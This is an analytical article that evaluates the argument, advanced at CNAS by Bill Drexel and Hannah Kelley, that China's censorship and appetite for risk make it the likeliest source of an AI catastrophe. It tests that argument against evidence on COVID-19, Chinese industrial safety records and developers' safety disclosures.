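# The argument that authoritarian China is prone to AI catastrophe

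## The 2023 essay and its argument

Proponents of the argument that authoritarian China is prone to AI catastrophe consider China the most likely source of a severe AI accident, mostly for political reasons. They argue that the ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP) hides disasters, handles crises badly and tolerates technological hazards, and they expect it to treat AI the same way. The argument took shape at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, and is most associated with Bill Drexel, then an associate fellow there.

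Drexel and Hannah Kelley, a research assistant at CNAS, made this argument in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs on 30 May 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and Geoffrey Hinton, often called the "godfather of AI", had just left Google to warn about the technology. The public debate was largely between people who feared extinction by superhuman machines and people who found that fear silly. Drexel and Kelley wrote instead about accidents. They began with Chernobyl, a disaster at a civilian reactor that happened while the superpowers were focused on each other's missiles.

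In 2019, CNAS published an article warning that the perception of an AI race would push every country to deploy unsafe systems. Drexel and Kelley also worried about haste, but they thought China was much more likely than its competitors to cause a catastrophe.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

The 2023 essay does not define catastrophe, but Drexel and his colleague Caleb Withers did so in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). They rank crises in four levels by how well a state can cope. An emergency requires a local response, and a disaster requires a regional one. A catastrophe requires a response from the highest levels of the state, which at first cannot manage its effects or mismanages them, and it causes large losses of life or economic value. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. An AI catastrophe is therefore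 an AI-related event at the third level. Humanity would survive it, so even people who dismiss the idea of extinction can take it seriously.

Because this scale depends on the response as well as the harm, the same malfunction could be a disaster in a country that contains it and a catastrophe in one that doesn't. This matters for the argument about China, because a state that handles crises badly will have more catastrophes by definition, even if it has no more accidents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper that discusses Chinese emergency planning, uses a threshold of deaths, injuries or property losses on the scale of a major natural disaster, which can mean a death toll in the dozens. This threshold is lower and doesn't depend on how well anyone responded.

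As for the accidents themselves, Drexel and Kelley offer three precedents:

- In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading temporarily wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. AI systems trading against one another could do the same.
- In 2022 drug researchers used AI to generate 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, by adjusting a fairly simple system.
- NotPetya, a piece of malicious software that Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017, went on to infect computers across the world. An AI-powered cyberattack could escape its authors in the same way and disable systems that societies depend on.

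These are all imperfect examples of AI accidents. The trading programs of 2010 were crude by present standards, the researchers produced their molecules as a demonstration, and NotPetya was a deliberate attack that did more damage than intended. The cases make it plausible that software can quickly cause large unintended harm, but none of them started in China, so the part of the argument about China needs other support.

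Drexel sorted the dangers more carefully in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, which Joe Webster published in his newsletter, the China-Russia Report, in 2023. Some come from new capabilities, such as help with designing bioweapons. Some are technical failures, such as a weapon that misidentifies a school as a bunker. Others arise when people build AI into complicated systems like finance and rely on it too heavily. Drexel and Withers kept this list and added the conditions under which developers work: competitive pressure, low spending on safety research, how long engineers remember past failures, and safety culture, meaning the habits and incentives that decide how seriously an organisation or industry treats hazards. Nearly all of the argument's distinctive claims about China concern safety culture. The technical failures, including loss of control (an AI system acting against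 its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse), could happen at a laboratory anywhere.

### The premises

Drexel and Kelley wrote a magazine essay, so the steps of their argument are scattered through it. They can be arranged as four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Censorship stops China learning from disasters, and stops bad news reaching those who could act.** Drexel and Kelley call the failure to learn "disaster amnesia". When an accident vanishes from the media, the public cannot demand change, the government is under no pressure to reform, and business owners find that carelessness costs them little. The failure of warning works through careers. An official who reports trouble to his superiors risks his post, so he suppresses the report, and the trouble grows. Their historical cases run from the famine of the Great Leap Forward to COVID-19.
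2. **China's public, companies and government accept more technological risk, and ambition and second place push them further.** The government wants China to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Drexel and Kelley add a general claim about rivalry between great powers, that the challenger usually gambles more than the incumbent.
3. **China's developers will have dangerous systems, built or copied.** In 2023 China produced about 45 percent more top-tier AI engineers than the United States, and in 2021 it had nearly 30 percent of citations in AI journals against America's 15. Drexel and Kelley grant that the most advanced systems were American. But developers can steal or clone a model, alter it and strip out its safety features, and they think Chinese companies are particularly good at adapting what others have made.
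4. **China's AI rules do not offset any of this.** On their account, much of the legislation serves only to keep companies obedient to the state and competitive with Western firms, and to suppress information that threatens the regime.

The conclusion is that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China."

The argument's premises partly depend on one another. Kelley told Webster that Chinese optimism about AI was not dangerous by itself, but that she worried about its causes, including disaster amnesia. Drexel said America was in its "Black Mirror phase" with technology, after the dystopian television series, while China was still in its "Star Trek phase". Kelley thought hard lessons had moved America out of the Star Trek phase, and she did not expect China to follow, because its media carried no such lessons. So if Chinese citizens and officials do learn from disasters, the argument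 also loses a good part of its explanation for their appetite for risk, though China's ambition and second place would still contribute to it.

The essay's premise about regulation answers an objection in two sentences. Both cover the purpose of the rules but not their effects, and a law written by a censor could still require a company to test its product. In the interview, Kelley wondered whether China's support for international standards was "all for show", and Drexel said that Chinese writers on AI safety existed but seemed peripheral. He also noted that a handful of Chinese nationals had signed recent international statements on AI risk, but said he was unsure how much influence any of these people had.

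### Three claims in one conclusion

"Most severe in China" could mean any of the following, and Drexel and Kelley slide between them:

- an AI accident is more likely to start in China than elsewhere;
- an accident, once started, is more likely to grow into a catastrophe in China;
- the total risk of AI catastrophe is greater from China than from the United States.

The risk that an accident starts and the risk that it grows depend on different evidence, since a country could have an ordinary accident rate and still be terrible at containment. Careless companies and a hurried government make accidents more likely to start. Officials who withhold early warnings make them more likely to grow. Most of the essay's historical evidence concerns the second risk, and Drexel and Kelley close by arguing that authoritarian states are prone to missteps that make an initial accident worse.

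The claim about growth also assumes there is time to respond. A cover-up matters far more in an epidemic, where weeks pass between the first cases and the worst of the harm, than in something like the flash crash, which was over before any official could have hidden it. AI accidents could be of either kind, so the historical record is a better guide to accidents involving an engineered pathogen than to trading failures.

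To get to total risk one needs another quantity, which is how much dangerous AI each country builds and uses. Roughly,

expected catastrophes = *N* × *p* × *q*

where *N* is the amount of hazardous AI activity, *p* the chance that a unit of it produces a serious accident, and *q* the chance that such an accident becomes a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is twice as high in China and *q* three times as high. China's total is then the larger one only if America has less than six times as much hazardous activity. Drexel and Kelley put no figure on any of these terms, and it is hard to see how anyone could have in 2023. But it does mean that a reader can accept everything they say about Chinese institutions and still think the United States the likelier source of a catastrophe, simply because more of the dangerous work happens there.

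They come close to admitting this when they write that AI disasters could strike anywhere, that smaller incidents already occur regularly around the world, and that the United States "in particular" faces a high risk of costly failures because it pioneers new capabilities. They also say that China's AI drive had not yet produced a crisis. These concessions are compatible with the claims about how accidents start and grow in China, but they weaken the claim about total risk, which depends heavily on the premise that Chinese developers will catch up or copy.

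All three claims are about accidents, not deliberate harm by the Chinese state. Drexel and Kelley mention the fear of deliberate harm early on, citing autonomous weapons and the use of AI in the persecution of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which they say already amounts to a catastrophe. They then turn to accidents as a danger "of equal concern". Deliberate misuse requires the government's control over companies and information to work well, while an accident can escalate unchecked only if that same control leaves the leadership ignorant of what is going wrong. These can both be true of one government at different times, but surveillance in Xinjiang is little evidence of whether a laboratory in Hangzhou would report a fault.

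### What the essay recommended

Drexel and Kelley wanted Washington to treat Chinese AI accidents as a top-level threat, and proposed that:

- government and industry tighten restrictions on the commercial flow of easily weaponised AI research to China, including through joint ventures and Chinese investment;
- American diplomats champion global AI safety standards;
- the United States and its partners monitor safety problems in advanced AI laboratories around the world and plan for failures that spill across borders, as Washington already does with Chinese biolabs, nuclear reactors and space operations;
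- American companies and the American government strengthen their own safety work.

In Webster's interview, Drexel said that China probably would not follow international norms without solid verification, which might come too late to be useful. He put more hope in monitoring, and in restricting advanced chips to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of reach. Kelley defended norms, arguing that even a broken one gives other states a standard for judging conduct.

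### Later versions, 2024 to 2026

*Catalyzing Crisis*, which CNAS published on 11 June 2024, is a primer for national security officials on large-scale AI risk in general, and its argument about China is one of its findings. Drexel and Withers call the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject. They attribute it to the CCP's push to accelerate AI, its record of crisis mismanagement (making an accident worse after it begins, for example by suppressing early reports) and its censorship of information about accidents. "Outsized" could mean larger than America's share of the risk, or only larger than one would expect from China's share of AI development, which is much easier to defend. They also judged that deep-learning systems did not yet significantly change catastrophic risk in any one field. None of their five recommendations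 names China, and the closest is that the United States should prepare for AI catastrophes abroad.

Drexel was the sole author of the next report, *Promethean Rivalry* (22 April 2025), which covers Sino-American competition in the norms of war, state power, bioethics and catastrophic risk. On catastrophic risk, he considers diplomatic agreements, industry forums and domestic safety cultures, and concludes that China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations", is likely the greatest source of danger. He rates the prospects for cooperation in this area "medium-low", the highest rating he gives any of the four.

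Drexel's diagnosis had barely changed since 2023, but he now wanted the United States to extend its lead over China as far as possible, and suggested that spreading American AI abroad might do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing. He also advised Washington to talk less about risk internationally, because some developing countries suspect that safety rules are a way of holding them back. Extending the American lead is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that countries in second place gamble more, since it would leave China further behind. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a critical paper on AI risk thresholds, cites the 2023 essay among works expressing the view that rapid AI adoption secures America's advantage over China. That description seems to fit *Promethean Rivalry* better than the essay, which called for more safety work by American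 companies.

Daniel Remler's *Red Lines* (2026) shifts the focus almost entirely away from accidents. Remler, a senior fellow at CNAS who previously worked on AI policy at the State Department, describes two routes by which Chinese AI threatens the United States. The CCP can use it directly, or it can spread around the world and create dependence, largely through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. He examines each route in three areas (military and cyber power, information and belief, and the economy), which gives six categories of risk, none of them accidents. He leaves uncontrolled AI behaviour largely to other researchers because it may not be unique to Chinese systems. The older argument appears mainly in a passage on biology, where he cites China's poor biosafety record and warns that negligent developers could let even well-meant research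 go wrong.

*Red Lines* supports two of the 2023 essay's premises. Remler finds that Chinese systems have trailed the American frontier by only about 3 to 12 months over the past two years, helped by training on the outputs of American models, which is close to what Drexel and Kelley predicted about copying. He is also blunter than they were about Chinese regulation, which he considers an instrument of political control. But he wants to measure what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, so he does not address which country is more likely to cause a catastrophe. When he does compare the two countries, he complains that a Western fixation on American frontier models has inflated the apparent threat from those models.

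CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a September round-up of the institute's work on Chinese AI, has a similar emphasis. Its main subjects are competition over advanced AI, open-weight models, the copying of American systems, and chip controls. Accidents come up in a proposal by Remler and Jacob Stokes for Sino-American measures to prevent them in military AI. CNAS takes no institutional positions, and the Hudson Institute, another Washington research organisation, now lists Drexel as a senior fellow, so the shift may reflect a change of writers as much as a change of mind.

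## Censorship and the handling of disasters

The premise about censorship combines two mechanisms, and the evidence for one is much better than the evidence for the other.

While a crisis is developing, officials who fear for their careers keep quiet and may also silence the doctors or engineers who would raise the alarm. This suppression of warnings mostly makes existing accidents worse. Disaster amnesia sets in after the crisis and mostly leads to new accidents.

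### COVID-19

Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, wrote a book on the Wuhan outbreak, from which the publisher adapted Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024). The main dates are:

- **8 December 2019:** The first patient in the official record falls ill, though doctors identify the case only in retrospect.
- **27 December:** Several Wuhan hospitals have reported unexplained pneumonia, and a laboratory in Guangzhou finds a new coronavirus in a patient's sample.
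- **30 December:** Wuhan's health commission asks hospitals for their cases and demands secrecy. George Gao, head of China's Center for Disease Control (CDC), learns of the outbreak from social media.
- **31 December:** Wuhan announces 27 cases without mentioning a coronavirus.
- **1 January 2020:** Police announce the punishment of eight "rumormongers", and a national health official tells the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release its results.
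- **3 January:** Hospital staff identify an infected family of three, none of whom had visited the seafood market that officials thought was the source.
- **13 January:** Thailand confirms the first case outside China.
- **20 January:** The epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan tells the public on television that the virus passes between people.
- **23 January:** The authorities seal off Wuhan.

The last week of silence before the public warning is the hardest to excuse. *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on internal documents. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. According to the accompanying memo, human-to-human transmission was possible.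 The next day a senior Chinese CDC official told state television that the risk of sustained transmission was low. More than 3,000 people had caught the virus by the time the public was warned.

National leaders had also lacked information. For almost two weeks from 5 January, the national CDC registered no new cases, while hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals. The AP could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them.

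China denies suppressing anything, and some outside experts defended the timing. Ray Yip, who once ran the American CDC's office in China, thought officials were doing the right thing even if they weren't saying it, and that six days was not an unreasonable delay. But his defence covers only the final week and does not explain the punished doctors or the missing reports.

*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) simulated the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities to estimate what would have happened if China's control measures had started earlier. It used phone-location data to estimate how people moved between the cities. In the simulation, starting one week earlier cut the number of cases in mainland China by the end of February by 66 percent, two weeks by 86 percent and three weeks by 95 percent. One week is roughly the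 gap between the teleconference and the public warning. Starting three weeks earlier would have meant acting at the start of January.

These figures are closer to an upper limit on what candour would have prevented than to an estimate of it. Lai and colleagues modelled the effect of introducing all the measures earlier, including the travel bans, but an honest announcement on 14 January might not have led to a lockdown that week. They also did not model whether the virus would still have spread abroad.

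The failure happened despite considerable preparation. Drexel and Kelley point out that China had spent $850 million on public health mechanisms meant to prevent another SARS-like cover-up. According to *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026), by 2019 doctors could report directly to the national CDC through an online system, a national exercise that July had rehearsed the response to an imported infectious disease, and the CDC director was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would recur. But local disease-control centres still answered to local governments, and in December the reporting system was bypassed.

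Yang also blames a scientific mistake. Experts put too much weight on the market and too little on spread between people. Experts anywhere could have made it, but secrecy and the hierarchy made it harder to correct. On 4 January Wuhan only let patients transfer to the designated hospital if they had a link to the market, so the cases that contradicted the experts' view stayed hidden.

China contained the virus at home and kept it out for most of three years, which complicates the essay's account. The country had reported 4,791 deaths by the end of 2020, or 3.2 per million people, according to the review *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*. The American figure was above 1,000 per million. The AP noted that even the late warning of 20 January left the United States nearly two months to prepare, which it largely wasted.

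In December 2022, Beijing abruptly dropped its COVID-19 controls, in winter and with many old people under-vaccinated. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the first five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths over two months, with a range from 0.7 to 4.4 million. Their central estimate is about 1,300 deaths per million people, well below the more than 3,000 per million that the United States reported over the pandemic. COVID-19 is therefore strong evidence that Chinese officials suppress early warnings and that the state hides its losses, but weaker evidence that China handles every stage of a crisis worse than a democracy would.

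### The older cases and their death tolls

The famine of the Great Leap Forward is the clearest example of suppressed warnings. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state collected grain based on those figures, and peasants starved while the reports showed a surplus. Drexel and Kelley put the death toll at 30 million, a mainstream figure, though published estimates range from about 15 million to 45 million or more. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that a free press and an opposition would have stopped such a famine, as they had in independent India. They also calculated that India's higher everyday death rate led to more extra deaths about every eight years than China's famine had caused. If they were right, censorship is most dangerous in sudden crises, and a country with low ordinary mortality can still be prone to catastrophe.

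Chernobyl shows both mechanisms. Soviet engineers learned of a dangerous flaw in the reactor's control rods three years before the accident, but nobody properly warned the operators. After the explosion, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. The essay's range of hundreds to tens of thousands of deaths is fair. United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people, and estimates that cover the rest of Europe are several times higher.

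Two of the essay's figures for China are much less reliable. The first is that at least one million people contracted HIV through the blood trade of the 1990s. In 2005 the Chinese government and UN agencies estimated that about 69,000 people then living with HIV had caught it by selling or receiving blood. That estimate excludes people who had already died, and local officials had strong reasons to hide cases, but the figure of one million is an unofficial estimate that nobody has been able to confirm. The second is that nuclear tests caused nearly 200,000 premature deaths. This appears to come from the calculations of one Japanese physicist, Jun Takada, and no public study of the population has checked it. The essay should not have presented these figures as settled, although secrecy is part of the reason they are so uncertain, which rather supports its complaint.

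Chinese officials hid the SARS outbreak for months. A little under half of the 774 deaths worldwide were in mainland China. The government then dismissed its health minister and built a disease-reporting system, which failed in Wuhan sixteen years later.

The Wenzhou train crash of 2011, which killed 40 people, is the essay's least convincing case, because the phrase "limited impacts on public safety" fits the aftermath poorly. Workers buried wreckage at the site and censors restricted coverage. But public anger was intense, and the government suspended approvals for new lines, lowered train speeds, published an investigation that blamed faulty signalling and poor management, and disciplined dozens of officials. The high-speed network has since grown several times over without another crash on that scale.

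### Does China forget its disasters?

China changed a good deal after COVID-19, though slowly, which suggests that its disaster amnesia is less complete than Drexel and Kelley suggest. Yang lists a ban on eating wild land animals in February 2020, a new national disease-control administration in 2021, and two major laws in 2025. The revised infectious disease law lets officials apply the strictest controls before a pathogen is identified. The new laws also forbid interference with reporting and protect people who report in good faith. Since February 2026, there have been rewards for whoever first reports a major outbreak.

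Yang gives a "qualified yes" on whether China will handle the next outbreak better. His reservation is about the first days, when it is unclear how serious the problem is and reporting it may still end an official's career. In February 2020 Xi Jinping acknowledged confusion and policy reversals in some places, but he treated them as gaps in laws and capacity and did not mention the incentive to hide bad news. The most important legal changes also had to wait until the zero-COVID policy ended, because the policy's legitimacy depended on celebrating success.

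China's forgetting of disasters looks deliberate in at least one case, the COVID-19 pandemic. The AP investigation behind ABC News' *Toxic* found that China had frozen research into the origins of the virus, closing laboratories and barring some scientists from leaving the country. Whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident remains unresolved, but if it did, China has made it especially hard to learn from that accident.

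The evidence from the chemical industry is also mixed. *Why do major chemical accidents still happen in China* (Bai, Qi and colleagues, 2023) examines 14 major accidents from 2012 to 2022. The most frequent causes were poor safety culture, deliberate rule-breaking, inadequate training and illegal operations, and the paper lists inadequate accident investigation among the industry's basic defects. These findings are close to what Drexel and Kelley would predict, but a study of the worst accidents in one country cannot show whether that country has more of them than others.

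Detailed information about Chinese accidents does exist. For *Analysis of chemical production accidents in China*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2024) collected 1,900 accident briefings, many from the websites of provincial emergency agencies. One describes a 2021 accident at a plant in Jilin, where a power failure stopped the ventilation and let hydrogen sulfide collect in a stairwell. Five people died, and rescuers without protective equipment were among those poisoned. Chinese engineers can evidently study accidents in detail even when newspapers cannot use them to embarrass officials. Censorship mostly suppresses the political lessons of disasters, but the essay treats it as though it suppressed the technical ones as well.

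### Safety records

Selected disasters are limited evidence, since every large country has had some terrible ones. China's overall trends are better than the essay implies. The Economist's *Getting safer?* (2017) reported 140,000 work-related deaths in 2002 and less than a third of that in 2016. *Work safety*, by China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group often critical of Beijing, gives about 81 deaths a day for 2019, or some 30,000 a year, and calls China "undeniably a safer place to work" than a decade before. The 2002 total seems to include ordinary road deaths, so the true fall is probably smaller. Coal mining allows a cleaner comparison, with official deaths falling from almost 7,000 in 2002 to 316 in 2019.

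In 2004 China gave each province annual "death ceilings" for accidents, and officials who exceeded them risked losing promotion, according to an American Economic Association interview with the economist Raymond Fisman. Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared reported deaths with these ceilings. Honest reporting would have put similar numbers of provinces just above and just below their ceilings, but the number dropped sharply just above, which suggests manipulation. This is the best systematic evidence that career incentives lead officials to hide bad news, because it covers many provinces over several years and does not depend on a famous scandal.

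But the same programme may have saved lives. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that passed the incentives down to city officials. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that politically connected companies had two to three times the worker death rate of others, and that the gap was smaller where safety regulators' promotions depended on meeting targets. Some of that improvement could come from hiding more deaths. Still, rewarding officials for safety can produce both real safety and falsified reports, and outsiders will struggle to tell how much of each.

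Civil aviation and nuclear power are the strongest counterexamples to the argument, because both are complex, dangerous technologies that China expanded very quickly. Chinese airlines had no fatal crash of a scheduled passenger jet between August 2010 and March 2022. China has dozens of nuclear reactors and has never reported an event above level 1 on the seven-level international scale. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it suspended approvals for new plants and inspected existing ones, which shows that it can learn at least from other countries' disasters.

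China's aviation and nuclear industries have improved their safety more than their openness. After a China Eastern jet crashed in 2022, killing all 132 people aboard, investigators issued brief updates but had published no final report three years later. In 2021 the world learned of damaged fuel rods at the Taishan nuclear plant because CNN obtained a letter that a French company involved had sent to the American government. The damage was minor, and China's nuclear industry has not yet faced the harder test of a serious accident that began the same way.

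### Democracies and disasters

Comparative research gives the essay some support. *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* examined flood deaths from 2000 to 2018 and found that democracy, institutional quality and peace all lowered the predicted toll. According to a summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, average flood mortality would fall by nearly half if every country matched New Zealand on all three. But armed conflict strongly affects these results, and China is not a fragile or war-torn state. Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016), in *Gimme Shelter*, conclude that democratic institutions do not protect people where corruption, poor planning and incompetent administration prevail. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) also links greater vulnerability to a weak ability to raise taxes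 and deliver public projects.

China combines undemocratic institutions with a capable state, so an average across all autocracies is a poor guide to it. Floods are also a poor proxy for technological accidents, because nobody can conceal a flood for three weeks and most floods do not result from a government rushing a product to market.

Democracies have also had many technological disasters. The worst industrial accident in history happened in democratic India, at Bhopal in 1984. A commission of Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident man-made and blamed collusion between the operator and its regulators. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, China was the first major country to ground the plane and the United States was among the last.

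The essay's own example of democratic learning turned out badly. It contrasts Chinese amnesia with the response to the February 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, after which legislators were working on new safety rules. Ohio passed some within two months, including a requirement for two-person crews. At the national level, both of Ohio's senators backed a Railway Safety Act, which cleared committee in May 2023 but never received a vote in the full Senate and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A free press kept the derailment in the news for months, but this did not overcome the railways' objections. The publicity did lead to a full public investigation, which has some value even when legislators ignore it.

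### From epidemics to AI

Whether officials could suppress warnings of an AI accident depends on who sees them. In Wuhan, nearly all the warning signs passed through hospitals and health offices that answered to the same local government. Users and foreign researchers can see a fault in widely used software, so local officials could not keep it secret. The historical record is most worrying for AI accidents that begin out of public view, such as a dangerous laboratory result or a malfunction in a military or police system. These are much more like Wuhan, because only a few people would know and all of them would have reasons to keep quiet.

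The nearest thing to a test so far is China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent by an Austrian developer that carries out tasks on a user's computer and became very popular in China in early 2026. A database under the industry ministry flagged security risks on 5 February, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. On 10 March the national cybersecurity response team warned that attackers could take full control of the software, even though several local governments were offering financial incentives to support it, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026). The next day the ministry's database issued a list of "six dos and six don'ts", according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). ForkLog, citing Bloomberg, reported that government bodies and state companies had been told not to install OpenClaw on work devices.

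More warnings followed from the police and state security ministries. *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026) described a surge of installations exposed to the open internet, and *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) covered official advice for users, companies, cloud providers and developers. State media spread the message, and WeChat users forwarded one People's Daily report more than 100,000 times. These do not look like the actions of a government that automatically hides AI hazards, and the warnings even went against what some local officials wanted.

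This case is still a weak test of whether Chinese officials would disclose an AI disaster. The software was foreign, so its flaws embarrassed no Chinese company and no official who had approved it. Cybersecurity agencies exist to issue such warnings and gain standing from them. Most importantly, the agencies were describing a hazard, so nobody had to admit that a disaster was already under way. China was also good at warning about hazards before COVID-19. Xi told officials to guard against diseases like SARS in January 2018, and Hubei, the province around Wuhan, rehearsed for an imported coronavirus in the months before the outbreak. A better test would be a harmful failure in a Chinese system that a provincial government had promoted, at a point when reporting it could still limit the damage.

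## Willingness to take risks with AI

Drexel and Kelley's Foreign Affairs essay first supports its claim that China is relaxed about AI with a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents saw more benefit than risk in AI, compared with 35 percent of Americans. The gap was similar in Ipsos's 2024 survey, in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese panel is more urban, educated and affluent than the population, but that could hardly explain a gap of 44 points.

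The gap between Chinese and American optimism about AI is less clearly a gap in willingness to take risks. Most people know AI as phone apps and chatbots, and people who trust the authorities to control a technology have less reason to fear it, though they could still want strict rules. Surveys regularly find that Chinese respondents trust their government far more than Americans trust theirs, although people in a one-party state may not answer pollsters candidly.

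Public opinion is also a poor guide to what developers do. In 2022, Americans were among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI, and that November an American company released ChatGPT and set off the current race. The essay mentions surveys suggesting that engineers in American laboratories are safety-conscious, but it has no comparable evidence about Chinese engineers. It relies instead on Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, who said the Chinese government would accept risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians".

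The little evidence available suggests that Chinese researchers worry about much the same things as Western ones. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities, and Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* found the laboratory's concerns and results similar to those of Western laboratories. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trained AI agents at a Chinese company said that the team took some of its safety cues from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. One remark on a laboratory tour is weaker evidence than a survey, but it counts against the essay's claim that Chinese society sees few downsides in new technology.

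### The gene-edited babies

The essay's main example of Chinese risk-taking is He Jiankui, a scientist who announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He probably failed, and may have made the girls more vulnerable to other diseases. Drexel and Kelley say that he expected praise and at first received it, and that the government turned on him only after an international outcry.

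This claim has some support, since the People's Daily website celebrated the births before deleting its article. But more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, finding that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. In 2021 China made implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Drexel and Kelley mention He's prison term but not the 2021 criminal ban, and complain that other new legislation left loopholes for similar research.

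He worked in secret and with forged documents, which suggests that he did not expect permission. Several American scientists also knew of his plans and did not stop him. The case is decent evidence that an ambitious researcher could evade weak oversight in China. It gives little support to the claim that the Chinese state tolerates such risks once they are public. It also counts against the idea of disaster amnesia, because the scandal led to a tougher law.

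### Does second place make a country reckless?

Drexel and Kelley cite no research for their claim that challengers gamble more than incumbents, but the idea is reasonable. Someone who is losing has less to protect and may need a risky bet to win. Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks showed in 1996 that American mutual fund managers who were behind at mid-year then tended to increase their portfolios' risk more than managers who were ahead.

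Great powers are harder to study because there are few of them and each rivalry is different. The essay's examples mostly show the effect of haste rather than of being second, and the one-child policy was not part of a race. The most relevant example is China's rush into the commercial satellite business in the 1990s, when it was a newcomer. In 1996 one of its rockets hit a town and killed an unknown number of people. Democracies also take risks when they fear losing. In December 1968 NASA sent three men around the Moon on the first crewed flight of its Saturn V rocket, partly because it thought a Soviet crew might get there first. The rocket's previous test had gone badly.

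A close race can also make the leader careless. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where developers can give up safety to gain speed. When all developers know each other's progress, the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows, so it takes fewer as the lead shrinks. A follower in AI, unlike one in the space race, can easily wait and copy the leader, learning about many of the hazards from the leader's experience.

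### What developers test and publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. Nine of the 857, or 1.1 percent, had a result available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

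Some testing happens out of public view, and companies may have tested models without publishing the results. CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese state, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in 2025. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports, so customers usually cannot tell which models did badly.

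SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, and there seems to be no comparable American figure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind normally publish safety results with their flagship models, but American companies have lapsed at times. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, and xAI published one for Grok 4 about a month after the launch. A fair comparison would also have to include small American models and variants, since such models presumably make up much of the Chinese total. The American share would be well below 100 percent, but it seems very unlikely to be close to 3.6 percent.

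The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. For the summer edition, the institute collected public documents and company survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including one from Beijing, then graded each company against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades.

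| Company | Home | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | F |
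| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American-owned companies average about 1.8 on the index and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. The Chinese companies do worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. They do better on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI. Several indicators reward companies for publishing information or taking part in Western schemes, such as the European Union's code of practice, so the index again partly measures openness.

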